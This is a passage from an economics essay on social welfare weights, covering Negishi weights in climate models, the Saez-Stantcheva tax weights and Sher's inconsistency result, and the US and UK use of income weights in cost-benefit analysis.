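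Argenziano and Gilboa describe the market's weights as "one dollar, one vote". They criticize markets for accepting the inequality, not for creating it, since trade only improves on what people already own. They also think we have to assume that the rich have larger weights than the poor to explain why the market selects one efficient outcome over another. This overstates the case, because A's ownership of nine tenths of the goods already fully explains the outcome. We need A's larger weight only to describe that outcome as the maximum of a weighted sum of utilities.

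The weights also depend on assumptions that the distribution cannot confirm. If A has nine units and B has one, and both have the same utility function, the shape of that function determines the weights:

| Happiness from y units | Weights for A and B |
|---|---|
| √y | 3 and 1 |
| ln y | 9 and 1 |
| −1/y | 81 and 1 |

If A had nine times B's capacity and utility were logarithmic, both welfare weights would be 1, so we cannot tell from what A and B own whether the market gives A's welfare more weight.

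### Climate models that favour rich regions

Negishi's weights gained a practical use in integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to estimate how much the world should spend on cutting emissions. Some of these models divide the world into regions and maximise the sum of the regions' utilities. A dollar adds more happiness in a poor region than in a rich one, so without further restrictions the best policy would include equalising incomes across the world. The modellers wanted to avoid this result. One group, which Stanton quotes, feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

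Climate modelers gave richer regions larger weights so that moving money from rich to poor would not raise total weighted utility. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions and record each region's marginal utility of consumption. They then run it again with the inverses of those figures as weights, which makes an extra dollar count the same in every region. RICE, a model that the economist William Nordhaus helped to develop, recalculates the weights for every period. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) gives a second motive for the weights, which was to obtain the same carbon price everywhere and so cut emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

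Now suppose A and B are regions that consume 9 and 1, and A can cut its emissions at a cost of 0.15 to prevent a flood that would cost B 0.1. A would lose 0.017 units of happiness and B would gain 0.105, so cutting emissions raises total happiness. But with weights of 9 and 1, A's loss counts as 0.151 and outweighs B's gain, so under the model A should let the flood happen.

A defender of the weights can point out that A could help B more by giving it the 0.15 directly, since B would then have 1.05 after the flood, compared with 1 if A had prevented the flood. This is a good argument for cash only if A actually pays. The modellers chose the weights because they did not expect large transfers, and if A pays nothing, B is left with 0.9.

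Stanton's main criticism is that the models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds them inconsistent, because they apply diminishing marginal utility between generations but not between regions. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as we do. With logarithmic utility, a dollar of climate damage to them therefore counts about a seventh as much as a dollar we spend on preventing it. The models apply this reasoning when it reduces what the present generation has to spend, but cancel its effect when it would benefit a poor region at the expense of a rich one.

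Rich countries already give some aid, so she rejects the excuse that redistribution is impossible. She would accept the weights if modellers explained them clearly, and she recommends publishing results with and without them. This would help users of the models, most of whom probably don't know that "optimal" means optimal for someone who gives the rich more weight.

Political limits do not require unequal weights. Lang keeps every person's weight equal and imposes the ban on transfers as a separate constraint, so the model rules out sending B money but still counts B's flood in full. Lang proves that equal weights raise a uniform carbon price only if poorer nations prefer a higher price than richer nations do. Equal weights could lower the price if, for example, poor countries suffered little from climate change but had to cut their emissions a great deal whenever the price rose.

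In simulations with RICE, Lang finds that equal weights raise the uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. The main reason is Africa, which has the highest damages from additional emissions, the fastest population growth, and a preferred price more than twice that of the United States. If prices can differ between regions, they are higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi's weights.

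Lang distinguishes simulating a market from recommending a policy. Someone can use Negishi's weights to predict what a market would do without endorsing them, but needs a moral argument for them before calling the result the best policy. Weights that change every period make even the simulation imperfect because, unlike Negishi's original weights, they distort each region's choice between saving and spending.

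Other economists use equity weights, which give a dollar of damage more weight when it falls on someone poorer. If the flood takes 0.1 of B's single unit, B's happiness falls by as much as A's would if A lost 0.9, so the flood costs 0.9 in A's money. The economist David Anthoff estimates that weights of this kind raise the social cost of carbon (the damage from one more tonne of emissions) by a factor of about 2.5 from an American perspective. From a poor region's perspective, inequality lowers the figure, because a rich region's losses are equivalent to smaller sums in the poor region's money.

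The equity weight on a person's money equals the welfare weight on their happiness times their marginal utility of income. Suppose an extra dollar gives B nine times as much happiness as it gives A. If the analyst counts B's dollar nine times as much as A's, the two have equal welfare weights. If the analyst counts every dollar the same, A's welfare weight is nine times B's. So an analyst who adds up dollars without weighting them is still choosing welfare weights.

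### Fairness in the weights on taxpayers

In 2016 the economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a method for judging tax reforms that starts by assigning each person a weight, the value of giving that person one more dollar. A small reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is an improvement if the weighted sum of the changes in people's taxes is negative. For example, if A's weight is 0.5 and B's is 1, raising A's tax by a dollar and cutting B's by a dollar gives a sum of −0.5, so the reform is an improvement.

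A utilitarian would set each person's weight equal to their marginal utility. Saez and Stantcheva also allow the weights to depend on ideas of fairness. The examples in Sher (2021), *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, include a libertarian rule that gives people more weight the more tax they have paid, and a rule that counts only people below a poverty line. The weights may also reflect equality of opportunity by depending on how well people have done compared with others from the same background.

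These weights explicitly include judgements about what people are owed, so they clearly don't come from maximising happiness alone. Sher objects that they can contradict each other. The method evaluates small changes to an existing tax system but has no overall goal, such as the greatest total happiness, by which to compare whole systems. Sher asks whether any consistent ranking of tax systems could agree with all its judgements about small changes.

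In Sher's example, the population consists of three equal groups, who live on the East Coast, in the Interior and on the West Coast and cannot move. Anyone who pays a fixed tax earns 1 unit of income, at a cost in effort worth 0.5. Anyone who faces a tax rate of 100% earns nothing and pays nothing. The weights are libertarian, so people who pay more tax count for more. The possible policies include these four, in which the transfer takes 0.01 from each person in the East and gives it to each person in the West:

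| Policy | Tax in the East | Tax in the Interior | Tax in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| East pays | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| East pays, with transfer | 0.51 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Interior pays, with transfer | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Interior pays | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All four policies raise the same revenue. When the East pays, its residents earn 1, spend 0.5 on effort and pay 0.5 in tax, so they end up with nothing. When the Interior pays, residents of the East face the 100% rate, don't work and again end up with nothing. People in the Interior also end up with nothing either way, and nothing changes for the West. Everyone is therefore indifferent between "East pays" and "Interior pays", and between the two versions with the transfer, so the method treats the policies in each pair as equally good, whatever the weights.

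The transfer is bad when the East pays, because people in the East are already paying more tax than people in the West. It is good when the Interior pays, because people in the East are then paying nothing. So "East pays" is better than "East pays, with transfer", which is as good as "Interior pays, with transfer". That in turn is better than "Interior pays", which is as good as "East pays". It follows that "East pays" is better than itself.

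Utilitarian weights avoid this contradiction. People in the East are equally well off whether they work and pay tax or do neither, so their marginal utility, and therefore their weight, is the same in both cases. The transfer from them to the better-off West is then bad in both cases.

Sher proves a general version of the result, for people whose utility depends on their consumption minus the cost of their effort. The weights are consistent with some ranking of tax policies only if they are "structurally utilitarian", meaning that a person's weight changes only when their marginal utility changes. Sher also shows that libertarian weights can be consistent if people earn the same amount whatever the tax. Paying more tax then always makes a person worse off, so a rule about taxes paid works like a rule about utility.

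Saez and Stantcheva could reply that a government only needs to judge reforms of its current system. But if a reform would be an improvement, the government also has to judge the system that reform would create. Sher shows that contradictions can arise even among policies that differ very little.

Structurally utilitarian weights need not count everyone equally. If A's weight is always twice A's marginal utility and B's weight always equals B's marginal utility, both weights pass Sher's test, and the government consistently maximises 2u_A + u_B. The theorem rules out many ideas of fairness, but it still allows weights that permanently favour a patrician.

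The origin of the weights is also unclear. Saez and Stantcheva wrote that they capture "society's concerns for fairness". Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, objects that this phrase seems to imply an outside authority, "perhaps a moral philosopher", who assigns the weights. The weights could instead come from the public, since Saez and Stantcheva also surveyed people about which families most deserved a tax break. But people disagree, and whoever combines their answers has to decide how much each answer counts.

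Manski prefers to include concern for equity in people's own utilities. If A is unhappy about B's poverty, helping B then also benefits A, and no outside authority has to decide what is fair. But Manski recognises that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination, and a sum that includes every social preference will include theirs. Like the neighbours who despised A in the earlier example, these people could lower the total just by objecting to someone else's benefit.

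### Income weights in government

Governments face the same choice when they compare the costs and benefits of a regulation or a road. Traditional cost-benefit analysis adds up money, so a benefit worth $100 to a rich household counts the same as a benefit worth $100 to a poor one. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies do these analyses, added an alternative to its guidance on regulations, Circular A-4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes income weights based on marginal utility as one of several new options for agencies. The formula was

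weight = (median income of the group ÷ US median income)^−1.4.

The exponent reflects the office's estimate that marginal utility falls by about 1.4% when income rises by 1%. A dollar to a household with half the median income counts as $2.64, and a dollar to a household with twice the median counts as $0.38.

If the estimate is right, every household has a welfare weight of 1, and the formula only adds up happiness. But if marginal utility really falls by 1% for each 1% rise in income, a dollar adds twice as much happiness at half the median income as at the median, and half as much at twice the median. The formula would then give the poorer household a welfare weight of 1.32 and the richer one 0.76. These weights would resemble prioritarians' extra concern for the badly off, but they would result from a mistaken estimate. Estimates vary. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance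 discounting* assumes 1.0 for comparing the present with the future, and cites studies that found 1.3 and 1.5.

The office made an exception for risks of death. American agencies put the same dollar value on reducing these risks for rich and poor people, although the rich would usually pay more. The office reasoned that this practice already includes a weight for income, so agencies should not add another.

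Many specialists opposed the income weights. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, the nine reviewers mostly agreed that fundamental parts of the new approach to distribution were ill-advised. One common objection is that regulations are a wasteful way to help the poor. If benefits to a household with half the median income get a weight of 2.64, an agency could justify charging median households $2.50 to provide that household with a benefit worth $1, even though the poorer household would rather have the $2.50.

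The objection is right wherever the government would actually pay the cash. Otherwise, the poorer household's choice is between a benefit worth $1 and nothing. Economists often defend unweighted analysis by saying that the people who gain from an efficient project could compensate those who lose. Sen, whom Stanton quotes, called such tests "either redundant or unconvincing", because if the winners do pay, clearly nobody has lost, and if they don't, the losers are still worse off.

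On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new guidance and restore the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In that version, the office had urged analysts to describe how a regulation affects different groups, as the American Economic Association noted when it announced the 2023 revision. In April 2025 the office's director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 guidance on federal programmes, which contained the same formula, and restored the 1992 version (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

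Britain has moved slightly the other way. The Treasury's Green Book sets out how officials should appraise public spending. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that a new edition appeared in February 2026 after complaints that the old guidance had favoured London and the South East. Adding up benefits in money can favour richer areas, because people there can afford to pay more for the same improvement. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where they are relevant, but London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance on analysing effects on particular places. The details are still being developed, and in May 2026 the government published the Department for Transport's *The role of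 distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), which reviews a method for applying the weights to transport projects.

The American reversal left cost-benefit analysis counting some people's happiness more than others'. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, adding up unweighted dollars gives a household with twice the median income about seven times the welfare weight of one with half the median. An analyst can defend the unweighted total as a measure of money gained, but needs a further argument to say that the project with the largest total is best.

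### Reading a tax rate backwards

Some people might hope to avoid the moral argument by finding out which weights a society already accepts. The formula that Sher takes from Saez and Stantcheva makes this possible for income tax. The best tax rate on additional income at a given level is

(1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + αe).

G is the average weight on a dollar given to people who earn above that level, relative to the average for everyone. The letter e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep, and α depends on the ratio of people who earn about that much to people who earn more.

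If αe is 0.5 and the actual rate is 60%, the formula gives a G of 0.25, so a dollar to the people above that level counts a quarter as much as an average dollar. But we can infer this weight only by assuming that the existing rate is the best one. Suppose rich taxpayers successfully lobby the government to cut the rate to 40%. The weight on their money rises to 0.67, although nobody has discovered anything new about their happiness or what they deserve. So these weights, like weights that come from bargaining power, may only reflect who got their way.

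Implied weights can still be useful for criticizing policy. If a government's income tax implies a weight of 0.25 on the rich and its transport budget implies a weight of 1, ministers should explain the difference or change one of the policies. But they could remove the inconsistency by adopting either weight, or a third one, and they can't learn from the calculation which is right.

Income weights based on marginal utility, like weights inferred from a distribution, depend on who is rich today, but only because a rich person gains less happiness from another dollar. A utilitarian who has measured that difference can use them to criticise the existing distribution. Negishi's weights cannot be used to criticise or justify it, because they change to fit whatever people own. If a court ruled that four of A's nine units had always belonged to B, A and B would have five each and the weights would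 change from 9 and 1 to 1 and 1. The old weights could not have helped the court decide, because they came from the disputed ownership.
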